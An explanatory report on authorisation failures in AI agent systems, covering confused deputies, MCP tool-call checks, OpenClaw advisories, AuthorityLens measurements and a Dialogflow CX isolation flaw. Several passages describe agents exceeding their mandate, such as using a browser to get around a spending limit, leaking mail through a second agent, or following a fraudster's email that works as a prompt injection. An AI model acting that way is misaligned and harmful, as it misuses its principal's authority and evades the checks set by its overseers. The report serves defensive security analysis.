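# Authorisation and access control failures in AI agent ecosystems

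## What does it mean to authorise an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it carry out actions over several steps. It can search a mailbox, query a database or place an order, then use the result to choose its next step. The software around the model, called the agent framework, passes it messages, runs the actions it selects and stores its state. Somebody has to give the agent a password, a payment card or access to a folder, and the services it uses have to decide which of its requests to allow. Authorisation is the decision about whether a particular party may take a particular action on a particular resource. Access control is the broader term for the rules and mechanisms behind that decision.

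The number of things that agents can act on has grown quickly. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public repositories for a single connection standard, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. They report that a rising share of these tools take actions rather than look things up. They also judge that few documented deployments can reliably trace each consequential action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated, and let someone contest it afterwards. They base this judgement on a narrative review of 89 sources, so it reflects published accounts of deployed systems more than audits of them.

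In a hypothetical case, a purchasing agent works for one employee of a company. It reads the employee's email to find out what the office needs, asks a second agent to search suppliers' websites, and pays with a company card. The employee has told it to spend up to 500 dollars, but the bank's limit on the card is 5,000 dollars.

### Authentication, authorisation and enforcement

Computer security had a settled picture of access decisions long before language models. *Computer Security in the Real World* (Lampson, 2004) describes one version, in which a guard stands between incoming requests and a valued resource. The source of each request is called the principal. The guard uses authentication information to establish who the principal is, and authorisation information to establish what that principal may do to the resource. It then allows or refuses the operation and logs the decision so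 that somebody can later work out what happened.

Principals are usually people, but Lampson also counts groups, machines and programs, so an agent can be one. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines the principal as the entity that receives authorisations and therefore as "the unit of accountability". If the purchasing agent logs in everywhere as the employee, the logs will attribute all of the agent's actions to the employee.

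Enforcement blocks a request once the guard has refused it, and it can fail even when everything else works. Suppose the company writes the 500-dollar limit into a policy service, which the payment tool consults before every charge. If the agent can also open a browser and use the card number saved on a shop's checkout page, it can bypass that check and exceed the limit, even though the rule is right and the agent's identity is clear. Authentication, by contrast, fails if the framework accepts a stranger's message as one from the finance director. Authorisation can fail even when the company has identified the agent correctly, if the rule it wrote allows any amount.

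In its simplest form a permission is a triple of principal, action and resource, and the guard's rule is a function that returns yes or no for each triple. Lampson proposed in 1971 to lay such triples out as a table, the access matrix. For the purchasing case it might look like this:

| | Employee's mailbox | Supplier websites | Company card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | read, send | read | charge |
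| Purchasing agent | read | none | charge |
| Search agent | none | read | none |

The 500-dollar limit is not in the table because an amount is not a principal, an action or a resource. A designer can include it by defining a narrower action, "charge up to 500 dollars", or can give the guard more information. Surapani and colleagues describe a request from an agent with seven terms: the chain of principals behind it, the operation, the target, the arguments, the delegated scope, the time and session, and the evidence of where the request came from. They offer these terms as a shared vocabulary, not a formal semantics, and few existing guards receive all seven.

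### Lists, capabilities and ambient authority

A system can store the access matrix by column or by row. A column is kept with its resource and is called an access control list. The card's list, for example, contains everyone who may charge it. A row is kept with the program and is a list of capabilities. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder's right to the object it identifies.

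Access control lists and capabilities hold the same information, and many computer scientists concluded that they are equivalent. *Capability Myths Demolished*, a 2003 technical report by Miller, Yee and Shapiro, rejects that conclusion. With an access control list, a program names the resource it wants using a shared system of names, such as file names. The name itself carries no rights, so a guard has to check whether the program may use the resource. A capability is a single reference that both identifies a resource and conveys the right to use it, so a program cannot refer to a resource it has no right to use.

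Access control lists also make it easy to rely on what Miller and colleagues call ambient authority, which a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a world of doors without keys, where a door opens if it "deems the person worthy". When a Unix program opens a file, it presents no credential for that request. The operating system allows or refuses the request based on which user is running the program.

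Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* compares two commands that copy a file, `cp foo.txt bar.txt` and `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`. The `cp` program receives the two file names as text and opens the files itself, so it needs permission to read and write any file its user might name. In the `cat` version, the command shell opens the two files first and passes `cat` references to them, which are all the authority the job requires. On an ordinary system `cat` still runs with all of its user's rights, but it doesn't need them to copy the file. An agent's request to a tool usually resembles `cp`, because the model produces text such as an account name or a file path, and software with broad credentials acts on it.

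Least privilege is the rule that a program should hold only the permissions its task needs. Miller and Shapiro give Solitaire as an example of the opposite. The game needs only a window, mouse clicks and perhaps one saved file, but on a normal computer it could read all of its user's mail without breaking any rules. Least privilege is hard to apply partly because an access control list must name its subjects, so administrators keep them few and stable, typically one per user account. A search agent that exists for ten minutes does not fit such a list, and in practice it will use somebody else's entry. Human behaviour is the other obstacle, because, as Lampson observes, people complain immediately when too little access stops their work, but too much access goes unnoticed until an audit or an obvious attack.

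Critics of capabilities long held that nobody could revoke them or stop them from spreading. Miller and colleagues answer that this is true of copyable keys, but that in most real capability systems a program can pass a reference only to a program it can already reach. An owner who may want to withdraw access shares a small forwarding program instead of the resource itself, and keeps the ability to turn the forwarding off. The credentials that agents commonly carry today are closer to copyable keys, since anyone who has one can often use it.

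### Hardy's compiler

Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* recounts "a nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. Customers who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. Hardy's colleagues wanted statistics on which language features people used, so they had the compiler write these to a file in SYSX named STAT. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory. That directory also held the company's billing records, in a file named BILL. A customer learned that name and gave it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler's licence covered BILL, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

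The compiler had permission to write to BILL but the customer did not, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permission. This made the compiler a confused deputy, which is a program that has legitimate authority and is led to use it on behalf of someone who lacks it. Miller and colleagues stress that the compiler used only access it was supposed to have, but used it for the wrong purpose.

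Hardy considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse output files in other directories, but customers had good reasons to want them there. It could refuse anything in SYSX, but someone with proper access to SYSX might want output there, and the directory had not existed when programmers wrote the output code. It could refuse the name BILL, but the directory held other sensitive files, and each new one would need another exception. The output code was correct when written and became wrong when somebody added the licence, for a sensible reason, in a different part of the system.

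He argues that the problem arose because the compiler drew authority from two sources, its own licence and the customer who ran it, and "has no way to keep them apart". Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler declare whose authority it was using for a given file. This worked for the case at hand, but some applications needed more than two authorities, and files were not the only things that needed protection. With capabilities, the customer would have given the compiler a reference to the output file, and a customer without rights to BILL could not have supplied a reference to it.

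Hardy also reports that capability systems turned out smaller and fast, but he had an interest in the claim as senior architect at Key Logic, whose KeyKOS operating system used capabilities throughout. His diagnosis does not depend on that claim. Miller and colleagues concede that even with capabilities, a program that holds separate keys but tries each of them until one fits can still be confused. An agent that reads strangers' mail while holding a company card also draws on several sources of authority.

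### The path of a tool call

Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data. A client in the agent framework sends requests to a server, which offers the tools. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can discover and invoke them on its own. Suppose the employee writes, "Please order the label printer Sam asked for." The request then travels as follows.

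1. The framework gathers the employee's message, Sam's mail and descriptions of the available tools, and passes all of it to the model as text. A check can sit here already, because an MCP server may list only those tools that the caller's permissions cover. A model that never sees a payment tool is unlikely to request one, though the server must still refuse if it does.
2. The model returns a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments: here, a charge of 430 dollars to a particular shop.
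3. The framework receives the call. It can compare the amount and the shop with company rules, or show the call to the employee and wait for a yes. The standard recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, but does not require it.
4. The client attaches an access token, a digital credential that lets its holder use a service within stated limits, and sends the request. An authorisation server issued the token earlier, typically after the employee approved it on a consent page, and fixed its scope, the set of actions it permits. That earlier approval was a check as well.
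5. The MCP server examines the token. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) a client must send the token with every web request, and the server must verify that the token is valid and meant for that server. It answers an invalid or expired token with error 401 and a valid token of insufficient scope with error 403, which is roughly the line between authentication and authorisation.
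6. The server's own code looks at the content of the request. If the agent refers to a shopping basket by its identifier, the server should confirm that this caller may use this basket, on every call. In the standard's words, such a handle "is a name, not a capability".
7. The card issuer receives the charge and applies its own rules, including the limit of 5,000 dollars.
8. The result travels back, and the framework adds it to the text that the model reads next. The client can validate the result first, and should log the call.

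A deployment can conform to the Model Context Protocol and still lack several of these checks. The protocol makes authorisation optional, and under it, servers that run as local programs should take their credentials from their environment, which is another case of ambient authority. Permissions can also accumulate during a task, because a client acting for a user should respond to a 403 error by requesting a new token that adds the missing scope to those it already had.

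The checks also can't easily replace one another, because each uses different information. The card issuer receives the amount and the shop, but not Sam's message. The framework has the whole conversation but may not have any record of who owns the basket. The classical rule here is complete mediation, which *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*, a short guide to the 1975 tutorial, quotes as "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." Surapani and colleagues apply it to agents by making the decision at the time of the tool call, instead of relying on a broad credential granted at the start.

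### Why the model's choice is not a decision to permit

At step 2 the model selected a payment. Surapani and colleagues distinguish such a selection from permission. In their account, "the model proposes", and the system around it must still authenticate the principals, decide, enforce the decision and record it. The distinction is especially easy to miss when the model's instructions include the limit and the model has evidently taken it into account.

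A guard in Lampson's sense applies a rule that a request cannot change. A language model does not keep the rule separate from the request. It receives the employee's instruction, the company's policy and a stranger's email as text, and any of them can change its output. Prompt injection exploits this lack of separation by placing text in material the model reads, which the model then follows as an instruction. For the same reason, a 500-dollar spending limit written in the prompt makes a 900-dollar order less likely but does not block it.

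In Lampson's terms, a system's trusted computing base is the collection of hardware, software and settings on which its security depends. He wants the guard kept separate so that it can stay simple. If the model's own refusal is the only thing preventing a stranger's email from triggering a payment on the company card, the entire model is part of the trusted computing base, and nobody can inspect it the way an auditor inspects a twenty-line rule. A company may still appoint a second model as the guard and set up the system so that its refusals block the payment. The second model's output is then an authorisation decision, because the company gave it that role, and its error rate becomes a property of the company's access control. Surapani and colleagues assume only that models are unreliable, and the argument does not require them to be malicious.

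### Mandate and effective authority

The mandate is what the principal meant the agent to do, as far as instructions and policy show. For the purchasing agent, it is roughly to buy the label printer that Sam needs from a reputable shop for at most 500 dollars. The employee did not say whether the limit covers delivery, or whether it applies to each order or to all orders combined. Surapani and colleagues note that users often delegate to agents implicitly, by stating a goal like this one rather than an "authorisation envelope", their term for an explicit statement of the permitted operations, objects, recipients and time. Ordinary token scopes do not fill the gap. A scope such as `email.send` lets its holder send mail but does not specify to whom or for what task.

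Effective authority is everything the agent can cause with its tools, credentials and network access. The idea goes back to Miller and Shapiro's distinction between permission and authority. Permission covers what a program may do to the things it can reach directly, while authority also covers what it can cause through other programs. In their example, Bob may not read the password file, but Alice may, and she sends him copies, so Bob has the authority to read the file without having permission.

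The purchasing case contains a similar path. The purchasing agent can read the mailbox but has no access to the web, while the search agent can visit websites but has no access to the mailbox. If the purchasing agent puts a confidential message into a search request, the search agent can type it into a form on a supplier's site. Together they can publish the employee's mail, although no cell of the access matrix shows this effect. Permitted purchases can also add up. Ten orders of 480 dollars each stay under the limits of 500 dollars per order and 5,000 dollars in total on the card, so a check on individual charges will pass all ten.

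Miller and Shapiro describe two ways to bound effective authority. The first uses only the arrangement of permissions and in effect treats every program as hostile, assuming that if a path exists, something will take it. The second also considers how particular programs behave, which gives a tighter bound if that behaviour is dependable. A forwarding program of a few lines can justify the tighter bound, but a language model that reads strangers' mail hardly can, so for agents the more cautious bound is usually the one to plan with.

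Let M be the set of effects that the mandate covers and E the set that the agent can cause. If E leaves out something in M, the agent gets stuck and the employee complains, but if E includes something outside M, nothing happens for a while, which restates Lampson's point about excess access. Under least privilege, E should be as close to M as the work allows. Miller and Shapiro add that it is unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder meant the rule to limit permissions or authority. The two can differ greatly, as in the mailbox leak, where each agent's permissions look modest but the pair can still give away everything the employee has written.

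Public records of access failures mostly concern flaws in particular products. A security advisory is a published notice of a flaw in a software product, usually with the affected versions and a remedy. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the public list that gives each disclosed product vulnerability its own identifier. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) is the standard catalogue of types of software weakness, and many CVE entries can share one CWE type. An MCP server that skips the token check at step 5 is easy to record in these systems, but ten unwanted orders are harder to record when every component handled them as its owners had configured it to.

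## Where do access checks fail inside agent software?

Much of the public record of access failures in agent software concerns OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that people install on their own computers and talk to through chat services such as Telegram, Slack and Discord. It can read files, run commands, control a browser and send messages in its owner's name. It first appeared in November 2025 as Clawdbot and took its present name in late January 2026. Within weeks, more than 200,000 people had starred it on GitHub, which hosts its code. The attention drew security researchers before the project had a mature process for handling their reports. Two research groups have since used different records to count the reported problems.

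### Two counts of reported flaws

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classifies 470 security advisories by the component in which the vulnerable operation takes place. Researchers filed the advisories between 31 January and 15 April 2026. The first 73 came from a coordinated audit, another 150 arrived by the end of February, and the remaining 247 came in March and April.

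| Component | What it does | Advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | authenticates connections and passes messages between the other parts | 121 |
| Message channels | receive messages from 15 chat and phone services | 119 |
| Command policy | decides which commands may run on the owner's computer | 77 |
| Tool dispatch | carries out the tool calls that the model requests | 69 |
| Container boundary | confines tools to an isolated environment | 39 |
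| Plugins and skills | add extensions written by third parties | 28 |
| All others | the model's input text, the host machine, the model provider, messages between agents | 17 |

The gateway also had the most advisories of critical severity (7) and high severity (47). These figures include flaws other than access failures. The gateway's advisories cover web-page injection and leaked tokens as well as missing permission checks, and some of those for tool dispatch concern programs that run out of memory. Suwansathit and colleagues don't explain how they assigned the labels, report how well different readers agreed on them, or discuss limitations. Their analysis of causes relies mainly on an earlier snapshot from February, which had 190 advisories. The command policy was the largest group in that snapshot, with 46 advisories (24.2%). By April its count had risen to 77, but its share had fallen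 to 16.4%. The shares evidently depend on where researchers were looking, so they are a poor guide to the relative risk of each component.

In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) gathered more than 25,000 posts written between January and July 2026 on 13 Reddit forums, and 358 security-labelled issues from OpenClaw's GitHub repository. Two language models screened the Reddit posts, and the researchers read the 1,218 that both models flagged. After this manual review, they kept 162 posts and 180 issues that described a concrete security concern.

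Two annotators then gave each report one or more CWE types, and a third settled disagreements. A report received several types only if it showed evidence of several distinct weaknesses. The two annotators agreed exactly on 95.1% of the posts and 97.2% of the issues. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.875 for posts and 0.905 for issues. The annotation yielded 521 CWE instances of 59 types. Access problems, which include authentication and privilege management as well as authorisation, were the largest group, with 184 instances (35.3%). Exposure of sensitive data (96) was next, followed by injection (87), in which untrusted input changes what a program or model does.

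The 35.3% figure depends heavily on Reddit posts, the less detailed of the two sources. They supplied 329 of the 521 instances, about two per post, while GitHub issues supplied about one each. Annotators used broad CWE types for the many posts that lacked technical detail. One user wrote that after installation the agent "started to send messages in my Discord and Instagram" without permission. Such a post doesn't show whether a check failed or the user had connected those accounts with more access than they realised.

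The screening may also have missed relevant posts. Akhond and colleagues read 200 posts that both models had rejected and found none that belonged in the study. That result is still consistent with a miss rate of about 1.5%, which would mean around 350 missed posts among the roughly 24,000 excluded, more than twice the number they kept. They therefore call their counts lower bounds.

Neither study counts confirmed attacks. An advisory does not show whether anybody used the flaw against a real installation. Akhond and colleagues describe their material as reports of concerns and did not test whether the weaknesses were exploitable. The two counts also cover the same product over overlapping months, so they are not independent, and some GitHub issues may describe flaws that also have advisories. The counts are more useful for identifying recurring faults than for estimating how often agents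 fail.

### Names that people can change

Suppose the purchasing agent takes requests by chat, and the employee wants only Sam to be able to place orders. This is usually done with an allowlist, a list of the senders whose messages the agent will act on. The framework must then check whether each incoming message comes from the Sam on the list.

Until February 2026, OpenClaw's plugin for Nextcloud Talk, a chat service that organisations can run themselves, checked message senders against its allowlist incorrectly. OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, lists the flaw as *GHSA-r5h9-vjqc-hq3r* (2026). The chat server sends the plugin each sender's permanent identifier and display name, which users can change whenever they like. The plugin first compared the identifier with the allowlist. If that didn't match, it compared the display name and accepted the sender if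 that matched instead.

The optional plugin wrongly assumed that a display name identifies a person. Even a correct allowlist could not prevent the failure, which came one step earlier, in establishing who was asking. The entry therefore lists the flaw as CWE-290, authentication bypass by spoofing. Its severity score is 9.3 out of 10, partly because an attacker needed no existing privileges and no action by the victim. The flaw affected only this plugin, in versions up to 2026.2.2, and version 2026.2.6 fixed it.

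Suwansathit and colleagues compared the code before and after the repair. The developers had deleted the comparison with the display name. They had included it deliberately, as a convenience, and the function had a separate return value for a match by name. The Telegram plugin had a similar flaw, and the developers had written an automated test to confirm that the agent accepted people by username. After the repair, the same test confirms that the agent refuses them. Testing had not caught the problem because the software was doing what the developers intended.

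Telegram usernames are also weak identifiers because they can pass from one person to another. If Sam gives up a username and a stranger registers it, an allowlist entry that was right when the employee wrote it now admits the stranger. Removing usernames from the check would by itself have locked out everyone whom owners had listed by username, so the developers supplied a repair tool that looks up the permanent number behind each username and rewrites the owner's settings.

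Of the 35 advisories on message channels in the February snapshot, 13 had this cause, affecting Google Chat, Discord, Matrix, iMessage and other services. The mistake also recurred in the Nextcloud plugin. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-35624*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, OpenClaw before version 2026.3.22 matched chat rooms by name instead of by a stable token, so a room with a similar name could pass for a protected one. The February repair had fixed this for people but not for rooms. OSV's *CVE-2026-35624* (2026) gives the flaw a severity of only 2.3.

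### Commands judged by their text

OpenClaw can run shell commands, which are lines of text that the operating system's shell interprets to start programs. Its command policy has an allowlist of commands it may run without asking the owner. To apply the allowlist, OpenClaw has to predict from a command's text which programs the shell will start and with which options.

Between 22 and 24 February, the developers patched flaws described in three advisories, in which the framework wrongly predicted what a command would do. In the first, the framework and the shell split quoted text differently, so the shell could interpret text as a command when the framework had not. In the second, the framework treated each program file as doing one job, although some files contain many programs and choose among them at run time. In the third, the framework recognised forbidden options only when they were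 spelled in full, although many programs also accept shortened forms.

The developers treated these as separate bugs, but Suwansathit and colleagues trace all three to the same assumption, that the text of a command is enough to establish what it will do. An attacker can get around a rule about text by finding a single wording that the rule's author overlooked and that leads to the same result. Similarly, a company that enforced the 500-dollar limit by searching each order for a dollar amount would miss orders priced in euros.

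The repaired policy now rejects several kinds of command that it can't interpret. Suwansathit and colleagues also suggest starting approved programs directly with a list of arguments, without going through the shell. This would remove one layer of interpretation, but somebody would still have to decide which arguments are acceptable for each program, and that requires knowing what the program does with them.

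### Every component with its own rule

OpenClaw had many access checks, but its 15 channel adapters, which connect it to chat and phone services, shared no common function for establishing a sender's identity, and each applied its own rule. The classical principle of complete mediation requires a system to check every access, but it does not specify who should write the checks.

They also had no common way to verify webhooks, which are messages that an outside service sends automatically when something happens. A service can sign its webhooks so that the receiver can confirm where they came from. Ten advisories in the February snapshot concern adapters that did not verify webhooks properly, often because they made an exception for messages that appeared to come from the same machine or through a trusted relay. For the phone service Twilio, this exception was an option described in the documentation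 as "less secure".

Suwansathit and colleagues argue that a single identity function, which developers write and audit once, would have prevented all 13 name-matching flaws. A mistake in that function, such as accepting display names, would have affected every adapter from the start, but developers could have fixed it with one repair and auditors would have had only one place to look.

Rules can also interfere with each other inside a single component. The plugin for the streaming service Twitch had one setting for permitted senders and another for permitted roles, such as moderator. OSV's *CVE-2026-28448* (2026) records that, in versions before 2026.2.1, the plugin ignored the list of senders if the owner had left the roles empty. An owner who had listed two people could reasonably believe that nobody else could reach the agent. The plugin could correctly identify an unlisted sender and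 still let them in, and the entry classifies the flaw as CWE-285, improper authorisation.

The most serious combination in the study involved the gateway and its neighbours. Suwansathit and colleagues describe three weak points:

- The code for outgoing messages let its callers choose which address the gateway's client would connect to.
- The code for tools relied on a convention that tools would name only safe addresses, although the client presented its access token to whatever it connected to.
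- The code that relays commands allowed anyone who could request a command to change the list of approved commands as well.

Each of these weak points was tolerable as long as the rest of the system behaved as its developers expected. Together they let a tool call by the model lead to unapproved commands on the owner's computer. The third is an access control failure even without the others, because permission to use a resource is different from permission to change the rules for using it. An access check offers little protection if those it restricts can change its rules. The developers removed the approval settings from the commands that the gateway relays.

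Information about who wrote a message can also be lost between components. OpenClaw lets one agent session send messages to another. Model providers expect a conversation to alternate between a user and an assistant, so OpenClaw stored these messages as the user's, with nothing to show that an agent had written them. A later version labels messages as coming from an outside user, another session or the system itself. The code that builds the agent's long-term memory now skips messages from other sessions. However, the model receives the label only as a short note in its input and may ignore it.

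OpenClaw also assumed, without checking, that its settings would not cancel the isolation of the environment in which it runs some of its tools. It passed those settings straight to Docker, the software that creates such environments. Suwansathit and colleagues conclude that Docker's defaults provided the protection and that OpenClaw enforced none of it. The developers had no existing check to correct, so they had to write one, and the repair added 691 lines of code and removed 6.

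*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) examines OpenClaw and three comparable frameworks: IronClaw, which puts security first; Nanobot, which aims to be small; and NemoClaw, which runs an existing agent inside a protective layer. In all four, the code that controls access to files runs with the same privileges as the code that processes incoming text. An operating system keeps file permissions under the control of a separate kernel, which ordinary programs cannot rewrite. Without this separation, an attacker who gains control of the code that processes text may also be able to switch off the code that protects files. The comparison covers the most popular project of each kind and leaves out coding assistants, whose makers usually control the environment more tightly.

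Owners make many of the remaining decisions. In the comments on the Reddit posts, Akhond and colleagues found 543 suggestions for making OpenClaw safer, and the largest group, 27%, concerned least privilege. Users advised one another to give the agent narrow credentials, such as a token that can only propose code changes. The researchers read this as a sign that people are making up for missing safeguards. The suggestions are evidence of what users worry about, but they don't show how many users follow the advice or whether it works.

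### An action blocked in one place and open in another

Even a correct check protects only the route it is placed on, as with the purchasing agent's browser. Pirch and colleagues found a similar gap in IronClaw, which runs its tools in a restricted environment with a list of permitted web addresses. These restrictions apply when the agent calls a tool directly, but not when it calls the tool through an MCP server.

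*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure such gaps. It starts with a fixed list of 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the working folder or reading a file of credentials. For each outcome, it looks for the smallest groups of principals that could bring it about together. A principal may be the agent, the human user or a second model that reviews requests. The group has one member if the agent can delete the file alone, and two if the user must approve the deletion.

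System authority and authority separation summarise a configuration. Let X be the set of all outcomes, R the subset that some group can bring about, and m(x) the size of the smallest group that can bring about outcome x. System authority is |R| / |X|, the share of outcomes that are possible. Authority separation is the average of m(x) over the outcomes in R, so a value of 1 means that each of these outcomes needs only one participant.

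They applied these measures to 13 configurations of three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode. OpenCode has a Build mode for making changes and a Plan mode for planning them, in which the main agent cannot use the ordinary file-editing tool. Both modes can still reach the same 537 outcomes, for a system authority of 0.896, and in both modes each outcome needs only one participant. The main agent in Plan mode still has the shell, which can change files, and it can pass work to other agents that also have the shell. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the shell, and the number of possible outcomes falls from 552 to 76.

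The modes have the same name and a similar purpose, so a user who knows one product could easily misjudge the other. To limit what an agent can do, a restriction must block every route to an outcome. If even one equally easy route is left, the agent can still reach the same outcome in a different way.

Codex's Full Access mode makes all 599 outcomes possible, and the agent can bring about every one of them alone. Its Ask mode, which requests approval for many actions, makes 597 possible. The agent can bring about 318 of these alone and needs the user for the other 279. The separation, which is the average number of participants an outcome requires, is therefore (318 × 1 + 279 × 2) / 597, or about 1.47, in Ask mode and exactly 1 in Full Access. Choosing Full Access adds only two possible outcomes, so its main effect is to let the agent act without the user in nearly half of the cases.

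In Gemini CLI's default mode, adding an optional reviewing model raises the average group from 1.857 participants to 2.837 and leaves the number of possible outcomes unchanged. The measure counts every reviewer as a full participant, however careless, and Chen and colleagues point out that people accept most of the permission requests they see. Adding an agent does not necessarily add a check. When Codex starts a helper agent, the helper has the same permissions as the original, so it can do alone anything the original could do alone.

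Chen and colleagues also found ways around the review of individual commands in both Codex and OpenCode. They reported them privately to the makers on 25 September 2026, but had no confirmation from either when they published. In Codex, files outside the working folder were still protected by a sandbox, which limits what a program can touch after it has started. OpenCode had no sandbox, so a command that escaped review could reach those files.

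These measurements cover particular versions of the three products. They count trivial and disastrous outcomes equally, and they show what is possible, not how often it happens. If the researchers missed a route, the true system authority is higher than reported. Such an omission is less likely to affect the comparison between the two Plan modes than the exact totals, because the comparison depends on a clear design difference.

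### One edit permission, many agents

Companies use Google's Dialogflow CX, a cloud service, to build chatbots for customer support, banking and health care. *Rogue Agent* (2026), by the security company Varonis, describes a flaw in how the service separated agents. Developers can add Python code to an agent's instructions, and a company can allow a developer to edit only one agent's instructions. However, all agents with such code in the same Google Cloud project ran it in one shared environment, where code from one agent could alter the files that ran the others' code. A person with permission to edit one of these chatbots could therefore read the others' conversations and send messages in their name.

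The permission check worked as designed, since the person was allowed to edit that agent. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the person's permission covered one agent, but the authority that came with it extended to every agent that shared the environment. An administrator who reviewed the list of permissions would have found nothing wrong, and Varonis reports that the customer's logs did not record the change either.

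To exploit the flaw, an attacker first needed the edit permission, so in practice the attacker would be a malicious insider or someone using a compromised developer account (The Hacker News, 2026). Only organisations that used the custom code feature were at risk. Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025, and Google released a first update in April 2026 and a complete fix in June. Varonis knows of no case where the flaw was exploited before the fix, and Google made a similar statement in Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026).

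Dialogflow CX had a separate, more conventional flaw in the same period. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4764* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a missing authorisation check in the function that imports agent instructions. A logged-in user with certain roles could gain further privileges and possibly take over the whole project. Google patched the flaw on 15 March 2026. A missing check can be fixed by adding it, but another check on the edit permission would not have fixed the flaw Varonis found, because the fault lay in what the agents shared.

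### Why some records show mostly injection

OpenClaw might be unusual, so records from other agent software are a useful comparison. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) searched the CVE list for flaws in software that uses the Model Context Protocol. The search found 119 records up to February 2026, but some were unrelated because MCP is also an abbreviation in chip design and other fields. Removing unrelated, duplicate and incomplete records left 24 vulnerabilities.

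In this set of 24 cases, He and colleagues attribute 18 at least partly to poor input validation and only 4 to inadequate access control. Seven of the 24 were command injections, in which a program passes outside input to the operating system as part of a command. Five were path traversals, in which a file path leads out of the folder the program was meant to stay in. Another four allowed an attacker to run code remotely. These three groups make up 66.7% of the cases.

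In *It's Not Just XSS Anymore*, Costa analysed 1,352 advisories on Python packages from the first half of 2026 for Safety, a company that sells vulnerability data. Costa classed 347 of them as concerning AI tools. Of these, 12% involved missing authorisation, 9% a failure to check who owns a requested object, and 8% missing authentication. In ordinary web applications and frameworks, the most common flaw was script injection into web pages, at 15%.

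| Records | Number | Share concerning access | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw posts and issues | 521 CWE instances | 35.3% | Most instances come from Reddit posts |
| MCP vulnerabilities | 24 | 16.7% | Very small sample |
| Python AI packages | 347 advisories | about 29% | One project supplies 120 advisories |

The figures for Python packages come from Safety, a company with a commercial interest in them, and Costa's article recommends Safety's own database. The underlying records are in the public GitHub Advisory Database, so anyone can recount the totals, but the division into AI tools and other software is Costa's own. One agent framework, PraisonAI, accounted for 120 of the 347 AI advisories, 38 of them on one day. When Costa excluded it, AI advisories still rose from 16 in January to 47 in June. However, the breakdown by type of flaw includes PraisonAI, so an intensive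 audit of that one product may account for a good part of the 29%.

The disagreement over injection probably has several causes, including differences in what the software does. Many MCP servers mainly pass an argument from the model to a file system or a command-line program. They often run on one person's computer and serve only that person. Similarly, a software library without user accounts has no permissions to check, so most of its flaws will concern the input it handles. OpenClaw takes messages from many people over many channels and must decide what each of them may do, so it has far more access checks that can go wrong. The small MCP set shows some of the same division. Its server flaws are mainly injections and path traversals, while He and colleagues find that authentication and configuration problems are more typical of the clients and shared development kits.

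The number of access failures also depends on how cases are labelled. One of the MCP cases concerns Anthropic's server for Git, a system that stores the history of a project's code. An owner could restrict the server to one repository, but it did not check file paths properly and could be made to act on others. He et al. label this a path traversal caused by poor input validation. From the owner's point of view, the server acted on a repository it had no permission to touch. If all five path traversals counted as access failures, the share of such failures in the MCP set would rise from 4 in 24 to 9 in 24 (37.5%).

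The choice of records may add to the difference. The dataset from He and colleagues includes only flaws with a CVE identifier. In Costa's data, 20% of the AI advisories had no identifier, compared with 10% of the others. If missing permission checks are less likely than injections to receive an identifier, a dataset built from the CVE list will underrepresent them, but neither source reports which types of flaw lacked identifiers.

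## How can an agent with valid credentials act for the wrong person?

An agent can also cause harm even when every check is in place and working. It presents a valid token, calls a tool its owner gave it and stays within every limit, but the action benefits someone who had no right to it. The agent is then a confused deputy, like the compiler in Hardy's paper "The Confused Deputy".

### An order sent to the wrong address

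Suppose the purchasing agent has found Sam's label printer for 430 dollars. Before ordering, it searches the mailbox for earlier messages from the supplier and finds one that a fraudster wrote to look like it came from the sales desk. The email says couriers cannot reach the office this week and asks for new orders to go to a unit on Harbour Road, where the fraudster plans to collect the printer. The model puts the new address into the order, which then passes every check.

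| Check | What it examines | Why the order passes |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | whether the agent may read this email | The employee gave it read access |
| Agent framework | the tool's name, the format of the arguments, the amount | The agent has the ordering tool, the address is ordinary text, and 430 is less than 500 |
| MCP server | whether the token is valid, meant for this server and wide enough in scope | The employee approved the token for placing orders |
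| The server's own code | whether this caller may use this basket | The agent created the basket |
| Card issuer | the shop, the amount, the card's limit | The shop is genuine and 430 is less than 5,000 |

All five results are correct. The fraudster has no token and could not have charged the card, but used the employee's authority by supplying one argument of a permitted call. No component checks the address against a company-approved list, and none records that the address came from an email. The logs will show an ordinary purchase by the employee's agent. A request for confirmation would help only if it displayed the address and the employee noticed the change.

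Tymshare's repair was to have the compiler declare whose authority it was using for each file. This does not carry over to a language model that reads the employee's request and the supplier's email as one text. *Silent Egress* (2026), which examines how web content can make agents leak data, also distinguishes the traditional problem, where it is unclear which principal the deputy serves, from the agent's problem, where it is unclear what the principal intended. The purchasing agent works for the employee throughout, and the employee would want it to act on some emails about delivery, for instance if the supplier had moved its collection point. A rule to ignore all such emails would stop the fraud but would also prevent some of the agent's useful work.

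### Allowing a tool and authorising one use of it

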